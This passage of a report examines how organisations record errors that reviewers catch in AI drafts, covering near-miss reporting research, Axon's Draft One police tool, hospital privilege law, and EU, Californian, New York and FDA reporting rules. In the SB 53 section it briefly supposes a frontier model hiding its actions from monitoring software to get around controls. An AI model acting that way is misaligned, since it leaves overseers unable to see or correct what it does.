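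The experiments didn't measure whether people report near-misses. Still, someone who sees an event as a success has little reason to report it, and a manager who agrees has little reason to ask for a report. Hospital staff describe something similar. For *A Qualitative Exploration of the Perspectives on Medication Error Among Healthcare Professionals*, Buragohain, Sarma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at a hospital in India. Many admitted that staff rarely document near-misses, and one nurse said that they "breathe a sigh of relief and move on". *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on incident reporting, describes 12 interviews at an Australian hospital in which some clinicians did not consider near-misses errors.

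Dillon and Tinsley use "near-miss" for an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. A later paper, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), explicitly excludes last-minute rescues. The findings therefore apply best to lucky escapes, such as the Crown Prosecution Service case, in which the judge gave permission to appeal without noticing the invented judgments. A doctor who finds a wrong dose during her normal check has more reason to feel reassured, because the check worked. But this is only one catch, and she doesn't know how many wrong doses she has missed.

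### People seldom report what they put right themselves

Researchers who examined 50 near-miss reports from a Dutch chemical plant found very few in which someone described their own mistake, even though the plant seemed to have solved the usual problems with reporting. Its system had run for about seven years, staff knew they wouldn't be punished for using it, and the plant's 200 employees and its contractors sent in an average of two reports a day.

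In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, Van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004) asked the operators on one of the plant's five shifts to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days. Whenever an operator realised he had made a mistake and recovered from it, he recorded on a small form what had happened, what the consequences could have been, and whether he would normally have reported it.

Twenty-one of the 24 operators took part, and they described 33 mistakes, only three of which they would have reported. One shift recorded about 2.2 recovered mistakes per working day, slightly more than the whole plant's normal daily number of reports of all kinds.

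The operators gave reasons for 25 of the mistakes they wouldn't have reported. Nobody mentioned fear or shame, though some of the plant's managers and safety staff had expected these to be among the main reasons. The table paraphrases the researchers' examples of the reasons operators gave, with invented equivalents for a doctor who corrects an AI draft.

| Type of reason | What an operator said | What a doctor might say |
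|---|---|---|
| Nothing to learn | People already know that this situation is confusing | Everyone knows the scribe mixes up drug names |
| Not suitable for the system | The system isn't meant for this kind of event | The form is for things that happen to patients |
| Full recovery | I made the mistake and fixed it myself | I corrected the dose before I signed |
| No consequences | The mistake had no consequences | The patient never received the wrong dose |
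| Other | I was too busy | My next patient was waiting |

On average, the operators thought the mistakes could have had consequences as serious as those of the incidents people normally reported. The actual outcomes differed because the operators had usually corrected the mistakes before they caused even a delay.

The result suggests that promising not to punish people won't be enough if they think a mistake stops mattering once they have fixed it. But this was a small study at one plant, and what people say they would report may differ from what they do report. Some operators may also have been unwilling to admit to fear, although they were willing to describe their mistakes. Fear may matter more elsewhere, since this plant had spent years trying to remove it.

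A reviewer might report an error in an AI draft more readily than a mistake of her own, just as the operators reported other kinds of failure. But most of the operators' reasons for not reporting would apply whoever had made the mistake. People may also feel partly responsible for an AI's errors. For example, a programmer whose coding agent deletes the wrong file may blame himself for giving it a vague instruction.

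### Time and fear of blame

Pharmacies are a useful comparison for AI review because pharmacists routinely check other people's work and some pharmacies have special forms for near-misses. *Causes of medication errors in community pharmacies* (El Hajj, Robinson-Barella and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 studies of why medication errors happen. The most relevant comments about near-miss reporting come from two English studies. One used group discussions with 67 participants, mostly pharmacists, in 2003 and 2004, and the other used a series of safety workshops at ten pharmacies.

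In one workshop, a participant said that pharmacy staff with a shop full of customers might not have time to stop, and could then forget to report the near-miss. Another pharmacy kept its form on the counter, where everyone could reach it. Its manager said that reporting had improved since the first workshop, but the researcher couldn't get a clear answer about whether all the staff had agreed to use the form.

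Other participants worried about what would happen to the reports. One pharmacist feared that a pharmacy with many near-misses would end up "black-listed", when the reports could be used to help it improve. The fear is reasonable, because a pharmacy that catches and records more errors may look more dangerous than one that catches fewer. Another pharmacist talked to a newly qualified colleague about a mistake but didn't tell head office, because the colleague was already devastated and might have left the profession.

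Fear may not always suppress reports of near-misses more than reports of harmful errors. As'ad (2026), in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, concludes from earlier research that workload, fear and reporting culture suppress near-miss reports more than reports of harmful errors. But a participant in one of the English workshops thought her pharmacy was very good at writing up near-misses and poor at writing up errors that had left the shop. Perhaps people are more afraid to report an error that reached a patient, but more likely to think a near-miss isn't worth the time to report.

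These comments show why some people don't report, but not how common each reason is. El Hajj and colleagues were also studying the causes of medication errors, so their review wasn't designed to explain reporting.

### What AI changes

When a pharmacist sends a prescription back or a doctor cancels an order, the interruption makes it obvious that something has gone wrong. Correcting an AI draft doesn't stand out in this way, because the reviewer expects to edit it. In the University of California, Irvine study, clinicians edited between three and four passages in the notes from each visit. At that rate, a doctor who saw 20 patients in a day would edit about 70 passages. One of those edits might correct a dangerous dose, but it would take her about as long as changing a word she disliked, and she would go straight on to the next line.

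Filling in a form may be a smaller obstacle than noticing, during a routine edit, that an error is worth reporting. Physicians in the UC Davis pilot took a median of 38 seconds to rate a draft, yet most rated fewer than the team had asked for. At that pace, rating all 20 notes would take nearly 13 minutes a day. But only about one in 20 drafts in the pilot contained an error the physician considered serious, so a doctor who reported only those would spend less than a minute a day on the form.

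People also expect AI to make mistakes. Many organisations tell their staff to check everything it writes, so a wrong answer can seem to confirm the warning and not be worth reporting. Similarly, an operator at the chemical plant left a situation unreported because people already knew it was confusing. But it is much more useful to know that an AI scribe confuses two particular drugs than to know only that it makes mistakes.

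People sometimes don't report an error because they want to protect the confidence or job of the colleague who made it. This reason doesn't apply when AI made the error, so a doctor who wouldn't report a nurse may be happy to report an AI scribe. Reporting is easiest when she is the first person to check the draft. If two lawyers miss an invented case and a third finds it, the third lawyer's report will also reveal that her colleagues missed it. Such late catches are especially useful for learning how errors get past reviewers, but they may be the most awkward to report.

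People are even less likely to record an error when they aren't supposed to be using the AI. Suppose a council employee pastes a resident's complaint into a chatbot on her personal account. The chatbot drafts a reply promising a refund the council doesn't offer, and she deletes the promise before sending it. To report the error, she would have to admit that she had given the resident's personal information to an outside company. If she says nothing, nobody is likely to ask, because the reply she sent was correct.

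A promise not to punish her for the AI's mistake wouldn't help, because she is worried about having broken the rules on AI use. The council could extend the promise to cover that, but its managers might fear encouraging more people to ignore the rules. The council also couldn't find the error in its own software, because the draft exists only in her personal account. An anonymous survey could estimate how many employees hide their use of AI, but finding out how many errors they catch would be much harder.

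Even people who are allowed to use AI may want to hide how much they rely on it. A lawyer who reports catching ten citations that an AI tool invented has done her job well, but her manager may wonder why she keeps using the tool.

### Which remedies have evidence?

In 1997 the psychologist James Reason set out five conditions for a good reporting system, which van der Schaaf and Kanse list:

- people who report are protected from disciplinary action;
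- reports are confidential, or have identifying details removed;
- the body that collects and analyses them is separate from the regulator;
- people who report get quick and useful feedback;
- reporting is easy.

These guidelines are sensible, but the evidence for them is uneven. The chemical plant protected its staff from punishment and received plenty of reports, but staff still left out most of the mistakes they had fixed themselves. Protection may be necessary where people fear punishment, but it doesn't convince people that an error they have fixed is worth reporting.

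The plant's diaries are the most direct evidence that a different approach can work. Operators wrote down 11 times as many recovered mistakes as they said they would have reported. The diary used a small form, asked specifically for mistakes they had put right, and lasted only 15 working days. The operators also knew that managers wouldn't see their answers. Any of these features could explain the higher count, though the UC Davis pilot suggests that a short form isn't enough by itself.

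The argument for giving feedback rests mostly on accounts from people who didn't get any. A nurse in Buragohain and colleagues' study had reported errors once or twice and never learned what the hospital did about them. A nurse Tucker and Edmondson interviewed said her colleagues had stopped suggesting improvements because nobody seemed to listen. Feedback can also show people how reporting helps. A pharmacist in El Hajj and colleagues' review explained that if one branch tells head office it has confused two medicines with similar names, every branch can store them apart. These accounts make it plausible that feedback would increase reporting, but they don't measure the size of the effect.

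As'ad suggests tracking the share of near-misses that lead to a change within 90 days, because long delays can make staff lose trust in the reporting system. The proposal is untested, and it could backfire if managers made trivial changes to meet the target. If the error came from an AI tool, the hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer to fix the fault, but it could at least tell the doctor that someone has confirmed the error and passed it on.

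Managers' behaviour may matter as much as the form. Tucker and Edmondson observed that managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were present on the ward. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study in which NASA recognised more near-misses when its leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the importance of the project. People may recognise a near-miss and still not report it, but they are unlikely to report one they regard as a success.

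A hospital could adapt the diary method to AI by asking doctors, for two weeks at a time, to note any error in an AI draft that could have harmed a patient. If it also kept the original drafts, it could compare the diaries with the doctors' edits to see which serious corrections the doctors had noted and which they had made without thinking of them as near-misses. The hospital would need to keep the diaries from the doctors' managers and let doctors include errors from tools it hadn't approved.

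## Why do organisations not keep or share the records?

Software can save an AI draft and the final text without anyone filling in a form, so an organisation could study corrections even if its staff never reported one. But a stored draft can help the other side in a lawsuit. It may contain false statements about real people, and comparing it with the final text shows how carefully each employee checks the AI's work. Most of these concerns are reasonable, though they are better reasons to limit who can read the drafts, and for how long, than to delete every draft immediately. Sometimes, too, the company that sells the AI has the data and its customer doesn't, or the customer's incident forms have no place to mention AI.

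### The police drafts that disappeared

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, has a tool called Draft One that uses a version of ChatGPT to draft police reports from camera audio. The officer corrects the draft, adds whatever the microphone missed, and signs a statement that the report is accurate.

Some of its errors could be serious. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a draft claiming that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, although the woman had said in the footage that there were no threats. The draft was only a test on a past case. In a live case, an officer who noticed the error would have deleted the sentence, and until late 2025 the software would then have deleted the draft.

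The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a US digital rights group, investigated Draft One using public records and Axon's manuals, and found that the tool saved neither the first draft nor any later version. Officers usually pasted the finished text into their department's records system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. Afterwards nobody could tell which words the AI had written, how often officers corrected it, or whether it kept making the same mistakes.

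Axon chose this design. One of its product managers explained at a roundtable that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and their lawyers. Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* reports another defence from the company, that police have long saved only the final, approved report. Another Axon manager pointed out that an officer who types a report in a word processor doesn't have to save every draft.

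EFF replies that a Draft One report, unlike a typed draft, has two authors. EFF seems to have the better argument on police reports, because a court treats the report as the officer's own account. If the AI wrote that a suspect made threats and the officer just didn't delete it, the court would want to know. The argument is much weaker for an email about a meeting.

The audit logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list the reports they had written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "Draft One".

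### What California requires and what Draft One now keeps

In October 2025 California became the first US state to require police to disclose that they had used generative AI to write a report, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 524* also requires a police agency to keep the "first draft", meaning the initial text that AI alone produced, for as long as it keeps the official report. The agency must also keep a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on.

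According to LegiPlex's summary, an early version of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft. The narrower rule loses little for studying caught errors, because comparing the first draft with the final report shows everything the officer changed in the end.

In response to this kind of legislation, Axon added a setting that keeps original drafts. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), it is off by default so that agencies don't start storing drafts before they have updated their policies. The setting is available only in the United States.

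| Record | Does SB 524 require it? | Does Draft One keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's first draft | Yes, as long as the report | Only if the agency turns the setting on |
| The officer's edited versions before the final one | No | No |
| What the officer typed or dictated to help the AI | No | No, only the fact that the officer did so |
| Who used the AI | Yes | Yes |
| Which footage the AI used | Yes | Yes |

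The third row matters because the officer can dictate or type extra details before Draft One writes anything, and the software works them into the draft. If the draft then gives the wrong street, the mistake may have been the officer's. The officer's notes no longer exist, and the recording won't show who made the mistake if nobody mentioned the street on camera.

An officer can also add details after seeing a draft and have the software rewrite it. The guide doesn't make clear whether Draft One then keeps the first draft or the last. If it keeps only the last, an officer could catch a serious error in an earlier draft and no record of it would remain.

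Agencies can still lose drafts they meant to keep. One setting deletes a draft once all the footage it was based on has been deleted. Axon warns agencies not to use this setting if they have to keep reports longer than footage. A Californian agency that ignored the warning could break the law without noticing.

An organisation that keeps the drafts can study the errors, but somebody still has to do it. Phoenix police began a 90-day trial of Draft One in October 2026. ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026) lists what the department will measure, including overtime, response times, arrests and the time officers spend writing. The list doesn't include the number of errors officers correct.

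Having no record of the AI's contribution can also weaken evidence in court. In November 2026, police in Gilbert, Arizona, used Draft One to write up a domestic disturbance arrest. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that a court commissioner found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight, because he had little information about how much of the account the AI had written. (He rejected the most serious charge for other reasons.) A saved first draft would have given him much of that information. The same commissioner had recently released a drink-driving suspect because of a report that an officer wrote with a different AI tool. Gilbert police know of no other commissioner in the county who has raised the issue, so this may remain one official's view.

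### Could a stored draft lose a lawsuit?

Suppose a hospital keeps every draft from its AI scribe, and the log shows that doctors corrected a tenfold overdose 40 times last year. Then a doctor misses the same error, and a patient is injured. The patient's lawyer could use the log to argue that the hospital knew about the fault and did nothing. Without the log, the hospital could more easily claim that nobody had foreseen the error.

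The log would have been the hospital's best chance of preventing the injury, but it also makes the lawsuit harder to defend. A lawyer whose only job is to reduce the cost of lawsuits might therefore advise against keeping it. But the hospital also has a reason to keep it, since it would have to pay for the injuries it failed to prevent.

In a criminal case, a defence lawyer could compare the AI draft with the officer's report and ask about every difference. California's SB 524 limits this risk by providing that a draft is not an officer's statement, which should make it harder to present an AI mistake as the officer's first version of events. According to state Senate records, the Assembly added this provision while the bill was under discussion. The lawyer can still ask why the officer changed something, which seems right because the defendant's liberty may depend on the answer.

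### Which hospital records does US law protect?

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act gives healthcare providers some protection when they send information about errors to an outside patient safety organisation, such as ECRI's. The law calls the protected material "patient safety work product". According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, nobody can obtain it through a subpoena or a freedom of information request, or use it as evidence. There are narrow exceptions, such as when every provider it identifies agrees to disclose it.

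Information can qualify in three ways, according to Mitchell Williams:

- a provider assembles it to report to a patient safety organisation, and does report it;
- a patient safety organisation develops it as part of its own safety work;
- it consists of deliberations or analysis within the provider's formal system for evaluating safety.

A court decision described in National Law Review confirms that material of the third kind can qualify even if the provider never sends it anywhere.

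The protection doesn't cover every record of an incident. In *Baptist Healthcare System v. Kitchen*, a patient sued over a fall in hospital and asked for two documents. Stites & Harbison's *Kentucky Supreme Court Clarifies Privilege for Hospital Incident Reports* explains that in December 2025 the court protected the hospital's analysis of why the fall had happened, including the facts in it. But the hospital had to hand over the incident report written at the time, because that report existed to satisfy state rules requiring hospitals to track incidents. Casemine's summary adds that sending such a document to a patient safety organisation as well doesn't make it privileged.

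That case wasn't about AI, so it can only suggest how a court might treat records of AI corrections.

| Record | Would the law protect it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The AI draft and an automatic log of edits | Probably not | The software creates them during ordinary work, not for safety reporting |
| A log that another law requires | Probably not | It resembles the incident report in Kentucky |
| A doctor's account of a caught error, written for a patient safety organisation | Probably, once the hospital reports it | The hospital assembled it for that purpose |
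| The hospital's analysis of why the scribe gets doses wrong | Probably, if it is part of the formal safety system | It resembles the analysis in Kentucky |

A hospital can therefore study its corrections in private, but the patient's lawyer may still be able to obtain the raw log. A law that makes hospitals keep AI drafts would preserve the evidence, but it might also prevent them from arguing that the stored drafts are privileged.

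The Act doesn't cover law firms or police departments. Giving their records to a lawyer afterwards may not protect the records either. ProAssurance, which insures doctors against malpractice claims, describes a court decision about materials that someone had produced with AI without a lawyer's involvement. The court held that sharing them with defence lawyers later did not make them privileged.

### The vendor may know more than the customer

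In August 2024 a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for reports written with Draft One, and the department struggled to find them. An Axon representative first replied that the software had no filter for such reports. EFF found that Axon then told the department that it tracked those reports internally and exported the data.

Axon has also planned to study the edits. Axon's *FAQ* (2025), from the month before EFF published its investigation, describes a project in which a language model compares Draft One's drafts with the reports that officers submit. The model summarises what each officer corrected, deleted or added, and removes personal details. Axon can keep the summaries for seven years unless the agency asks for earlier deletion, and it keeps insights indefinitely once they no longer identify anyone. Agencies can withdraw from the project. Those that take part are supposed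 to get more accurate drafts in return, but Axon doesn't offer them the summaries in the FAQ.

Police departments had no saved drafts to compare with their reports, but Axon had a process for making that comparison itself. When an officer rejects a whole draft, Draft One shows a short survey asking why. Axon uses the answers to improve the product, but a police chief who wanted to know the reasons would have to ask her officers again.

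Hospitals can depend on vendors in the same way. UC Davis, for example, obtained its vendor's measure of editing for only 960 of 7,545 notes. Before signing a contract, a customer could ask for better terms, such as the right to export each draft with its final version and a promise that the vendor will report errors found by other customers. SB 524 requires neither. It bars vendors from selling or sharing the information that police give them, except for the agency's own purposes or under a court order, but lets vendors use it to improve accuracy and refine their systems.

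Liability terms in contracts may weaken the vendor's incentive to share what it knows about errors. Contracts for electronic health records typically include a "hold-harmless" clause, which leaves the hospital liable if the software contributes to an injury. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the US health system MedStar, sees the same thing happening with AI and wants vendors to share responsibility, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). If he is right, the vendor has the best data on the errors but less reason than the hospital to learn about them.

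Corrections are also commercially valuable. Each one pairs a faulty output with a better version, so Amazon's pharmacy could use them to retrain its AI tool. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* says Draft One will learn an agency's preferred style from past edits, so that officers have less to change. A company has little reason to publish such data, because it could help competitors improve their products and would show customers how often the company's own product makes mistakes.

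Even if the vendor quietly fixes a fault, it may remain in drafts that people have already approved. If Draft One tended to change "no threats" to "threats", a fix would protect future suspects, but police would need to know about the fault to check old reports for it.

### A log of edits is also a log of employees

The audit trail in Axon's Draft One records the name and IP address of the officer who generated each draft. An agency that also keeps the drafts can work out which officers change them least. An officer who changes little may be signing reports without reading them, or may just have simple cases. Axon also advises officers to describe events aloud on camera to get fuller drafts, so officers who do this well might have less to edit.

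Once managers set a target for editing, the log becomes less informative. Draft One lets agencies require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words before they can submit a report. Police in Warren, Michigan, chose 10%, according to WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, which is about 40 words in a 400-word draft. If the only error in that draft were a wrong name, the officer would correct it and then have to change about 39 more words. Moving words counts as changing them, so shifting a couple of sentences would probably be enough. Anyone who later studied the edits would find one real correction among many changes made only to meet the target.

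Agencies can also have Draft One insert deliberate errors to make sure officers read the text. Axon's examples include a spy network of highly trained squirrels. The planted errors do little to measure how well officers catch mistakes, because the software blocks the report until the officer removes them all. An officer who notices an error that absurd may still miss a plausible one, such as an invented threat.

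Employees have good reason to ask what else their managers will use the log for. A hospital might collect corrections to improve its AI scribe, then use them to decide which doctors are too slow. Doctors who expected this could copy the draft into another program, correct it there and paste the result back. The log would then record only that a whole block of text had changed.

### Incident forms with no place for AI

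Many hospitals already collect near-misses, but reports of AI errors are hard to find later if they don't mention AI. Inspectors found this problem at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public health system. The VA let staff use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) covered 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other. Of these, 79 were clinical, and staff most often wanted the AI to draft notes or summarise a patient's care.

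The VA's incident system accepts reports of close calls as well as harm, but it had no specific way to report AI errors. The VA also couldn't identify afterwards which notes AI had helped to write. The inspectors concluded that the VA could not readily detect patterns in AI errors or investigate them. A preliminary memo, VA OIG (2026), had found that the officials responsible for the chat tools introduced them without coordinating with the VA's patient safety centre.

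This seems to have been more an oversight than a decision to hide anything. The VA treated its dedicated AI scribe as "high-impact", which meant testing it before use and having people oversee it. It didn't do the same for the chat tools, although staff used them for similar work. Its leaders compared those tools to search engines. After the memo, the VA began working with the Defense Health Agency so that staff could report AI-related events through the existing system.

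Other health systems are making similar changes. At the same event, held in or shortly before March 2026, Nicoleta Economou of Duke Health said there was still no standard way to detect AI's part in a harmful event or a near-miss. Duke, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a flag to its incident system so that staff can mark a report as involving AI. Clinicians who understand AI will help review some of those reports. Staff can send less serious problems to a separate inbox.

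MedStar has a similar option on its forms, but Ratwani called it "a weak solution" because staff may not realise that AI caused the problem. For example, a nurse who finds the wrong drug in a patient's notes may blame the doctor who signed them. Software could label AI-drafted notes automatically, so that investigators don't have to rely on the nurse's guess. This wouldn't work for text that a doctor pastes in from a separate chatbot, unless the chatbot kept a record too.

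### The case for deleting drafts

Some false drafts are better deleted, because someone could later take them as true. If police kept the draft about the hidden firearm, their files would contain a false claim that someone had threatened a woman's life. Labelling the draft as AI-generated would help only if people read the label. The AI scribe at UC Davis wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes. If the hospital had stored that draft beside the corrected note, a doctor or another AI tool searching the patient's record might have mistaken the error for a real diagnosis.

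Police may be able to keep drafts without publishing them. EFF notes that California exempts police narrative reports from public disclosure, and the drafts would presumably be exempt too. But lawyers may still see them and hackers could steal them, and each extra copy makes both more likely.

Keeping drafts may also make people edit less freely. An officer who isn't sure that a sentence in the AI's draft is right may find it safer to leave it alone if she expects a defence lawyer to question every change. An error she would otherwise have removed would then stay in the report, which is worse than correcting it without keeping a record. But she may also read the draft more carefully if she knows her supervisor can see whether she changed it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who can see the drafts and what they do with them.

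These arguments are strongest where the text is sensitive and the stakes are low. A therapist's AI-drafted notes contain private details, and most corrections to them will be minor. But if a police report could put a suspect in prison, the suspect also has an interest in the draft, and deleting it protects the police more than the suspect.

### Keeping less, for less time

An organisation could keep AI drafts just long enough to find the important corrections, then delete them. Axon plans to delete, within six hours, the drafts and reports it uses to learn an agency's style. Researchers also wait no more than six hours before phoning clinicians about cancelled orders, so a hospital that adapted their method to AI drafts could delete the drafts the same day.

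This would work for errors that people catch quickly, but much less well for those they miss. The invented judgments in the Crown Prosecution Service case went uncaught for eight months, and by then a short-lived draft would have been deleted. California's rule of keeping the draft as long as the report makes more sense for police reports, which may matter at a trial years later. The law may also limit the organisation's choice, because a lawsuit can oblige it to stop deleting evidence and the EU has rules on keeping some AI logs.

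Restricting access to the drafts and edits should make doctors less afraid of everyday monitoring, although a court could still order a hospital to produce the originals. The hospital could let its safety team read the drafts but keep them from the managers who assess doctors. It could also remove doctors' names before anyone studies the edits. VA OIG notes that guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommends voluntary, "blinded" reporting of AI safety events.

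Organisations can also share what they learned without sharing the drafts. The Apolitical writer suggests that public bodies exchange anonymised themes and the safeguards that worked, so that they don't each have to discover the same fault.

The method of anonymising records affects which errors can be found in them. When Axon's software learns an agency's style, it keeps only patterns that appear in more than 60% of the pairs of drafts and reports. This works well for style and protects privacy, since one suspect's name won't appear in most reports. But it would miss dangerous errors that are rare, such as a fault that invented a threat in one report out of every 100.

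Short summaries can also leave out the most important fact, which is whether an edit corrected an AI error. In Axon's own example of a summarised edit, the officer added evidence to document a weapon. The summary doesn't show whether the officer was correcting an AI error or adding an object that nobody had mentioned aloud, which wouldn't be an interception.

A person could write a more useful description in one sentence, such as "the tool reported threats when the witness had said there were none". This identifies nobody, and another police force could use it to test its own software on recordings in which witnesses deny something. The second force still wouldn't know how often to expect the error, so the first should also report how many drafts it had checked.

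## What do laws, standards and proposals ask to be recorded?

Laws on AI can impose three separate duties: to log what a system does, to let a person override it, and to report incidents to an authority. The EU's AI Act imposes all three for high-risk systems, but providers have to report an incident only once it has led to serious harm. If an employee catches a dangerous error in time, the system may log it, but no one has to report it. US rules on medical devices come closer to requiring near-miss reports, though they probably don't cover most AI drafts. Some voluntary guidance recommends that organisations track near-misses.

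### Three duties in the EU's AI Act

The main duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as "high-risk". According to National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Most everyday drafting with AI, such as writing code or newspaper articles, falls outside this class.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications. The system mistakes an applicant's monthly income for her annual income and recommends refusing the loan. An employee notices the mistake and approves the loan. In the Act's terms, the company that developed the system is the "provider" and the bank is the "deployer".

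| Article | What it requires | What it means for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life | The system keeps a log, but the article doesn't specifically list overrides among the events to record |
| 14 | The person overseeing the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output | The employee can approve the loan, and the article doesn't require her to record why |
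| 19 and 26 | The provider and the deployer must each keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months | The bank may delete the log after six months, unless another law requires it to keep the log for longer |
| 73 | The provider must report serious incidents to a national authority | The provider has nothing to report |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies the purpose of the logs in more detail than their contents. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and help the provider to monitor the system after sale. One provider might decide that this includes recording when people override the system, while another might log only the application, the recommendation and the time. A bank using the second provider's system to assess loan applications would have to compare the log with its own loan records to find out when employees had disagreed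 with the AI.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must show who checked each match, and usually two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 12 doesn't require the logs to record each person's answer. If the logs included these answers, researchers could use the two checks to estimate how many false matches both people miss.

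Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the definition that triggers Article 73. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
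- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, the provider has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. Requiring reports only of serious incidents leaves out most of what a safety investigator could learn from. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

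Some errors that people catch could still count as serious incidents, because an error can breach someone's rights before anyone notices it. Suppose a facial recognition system wrongly identifies a man as a suspect, and police hold him for three hours before they notice the mistake. They catch it before anyone charges him, but the detention may already have breached his rights. If an officer had rejected the match before police detained him, the provider would have had nothing to report.

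Article 26 also contains a duty that could apply before any harm occurs. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when people use it as instructed, the deployer must tell the provider and the authority, and stop using the system. One misread income probably wouldn't trigger this duty, but it might apply if the bank found that its employees had corrected the same mistake 200 times. The bank would know this only if somebody had counted the corrections, and a bank that relies on the system may prefer not to count them.

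### When the EU rules apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its rules. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for leasing companies, says they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the bank's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of a product, such as a medical device. The postponed rules include the duties to log, to allow overrides and to keep the logs.

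The duty to report serious incidents, Article 73, is in a different chapter. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the postponement covers only sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and that the general start date is still 2 August 2026. Read literally, Article 73 already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether any provider has to report yet. If some do, authorities could receive reports from providers that don't yet have to keep the logs needed to explain the incidents.

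### Some events before harm in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to companies that develop "frontier" models, which are the most powerful general-purpose ones. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident:

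| Event | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or copies them out without permission | Yes, death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No |

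The fourth kind could include an interception. For example, an engineer might discover that a model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring software, and shut the model down before it does any damage. The company would have to report this if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless it happened during a test designed to provoke such deception. The company wouldn't have to report a thief whom its staff stopped halfway through copying the model's weights, since nobody would have died or been injured.

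New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version tied reportable incidents to much greater harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Neither definition would cover a doctor who corrects a wrong dose or a lawyer who deletes an invented case. That is reasonable for laws about catastrophes, but they will provide almost no data on everyday review. China's rules are less demanding about risk but closer to everyday use. Wei and Heim report that since 2023 providers of generative AI there have had to give users a way to report problems, though users don't have to use it.

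### A malfunction that could do harm next time

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under Part 803 of its regulations, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. They normally have 30 days to report.

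This is close to a duty to report near-misses, but it is hard to apply to an AI error that a clinician caught. Suppose an AI tool that checks head scans for bleeding misses a large bleed, which the radiologist then finds. Whether the manufacturer has to report the miss depends on four questions.

1. Is the software a medical device? A tool that looks for bleeding generally is. An AI scribe that only drafts notes generally isn't, so the rule probably wouldn't apply to a wrong dose in a draft.
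2. Did it malfunction? The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If the manufacturer claims that its tool finds 90% of bleeds, it could argue that one miss is within specification.
3. Would a repeat be likely to cause serious harm? The patient's good outcome doesn't settle this, because the question is about next time. The manufacturer might still argue that harm is unlikely as long as a radiologist reads every scan.
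4. Does the manufacturer know? Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that devices may have caused, but they don't have to report malfunctions. If the radiologist simply writes a correct report, the manufacturer may never hear about the miss.

The second question is the hardest to apply to AI. It is easy to tell when a pump is broken, but an AI tool can be wrong in one case and still work as well as its maker promised. A rise in the share of bleeds the tool misses would be better evidence of a malfunction than any single miss, and a registry like Assess-AI might help to reveal such a rise.

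The FDA's experience also suggests that mandatory reporting produces more reports than voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers, who must report, submit 90% of the reports in the agency's central database.

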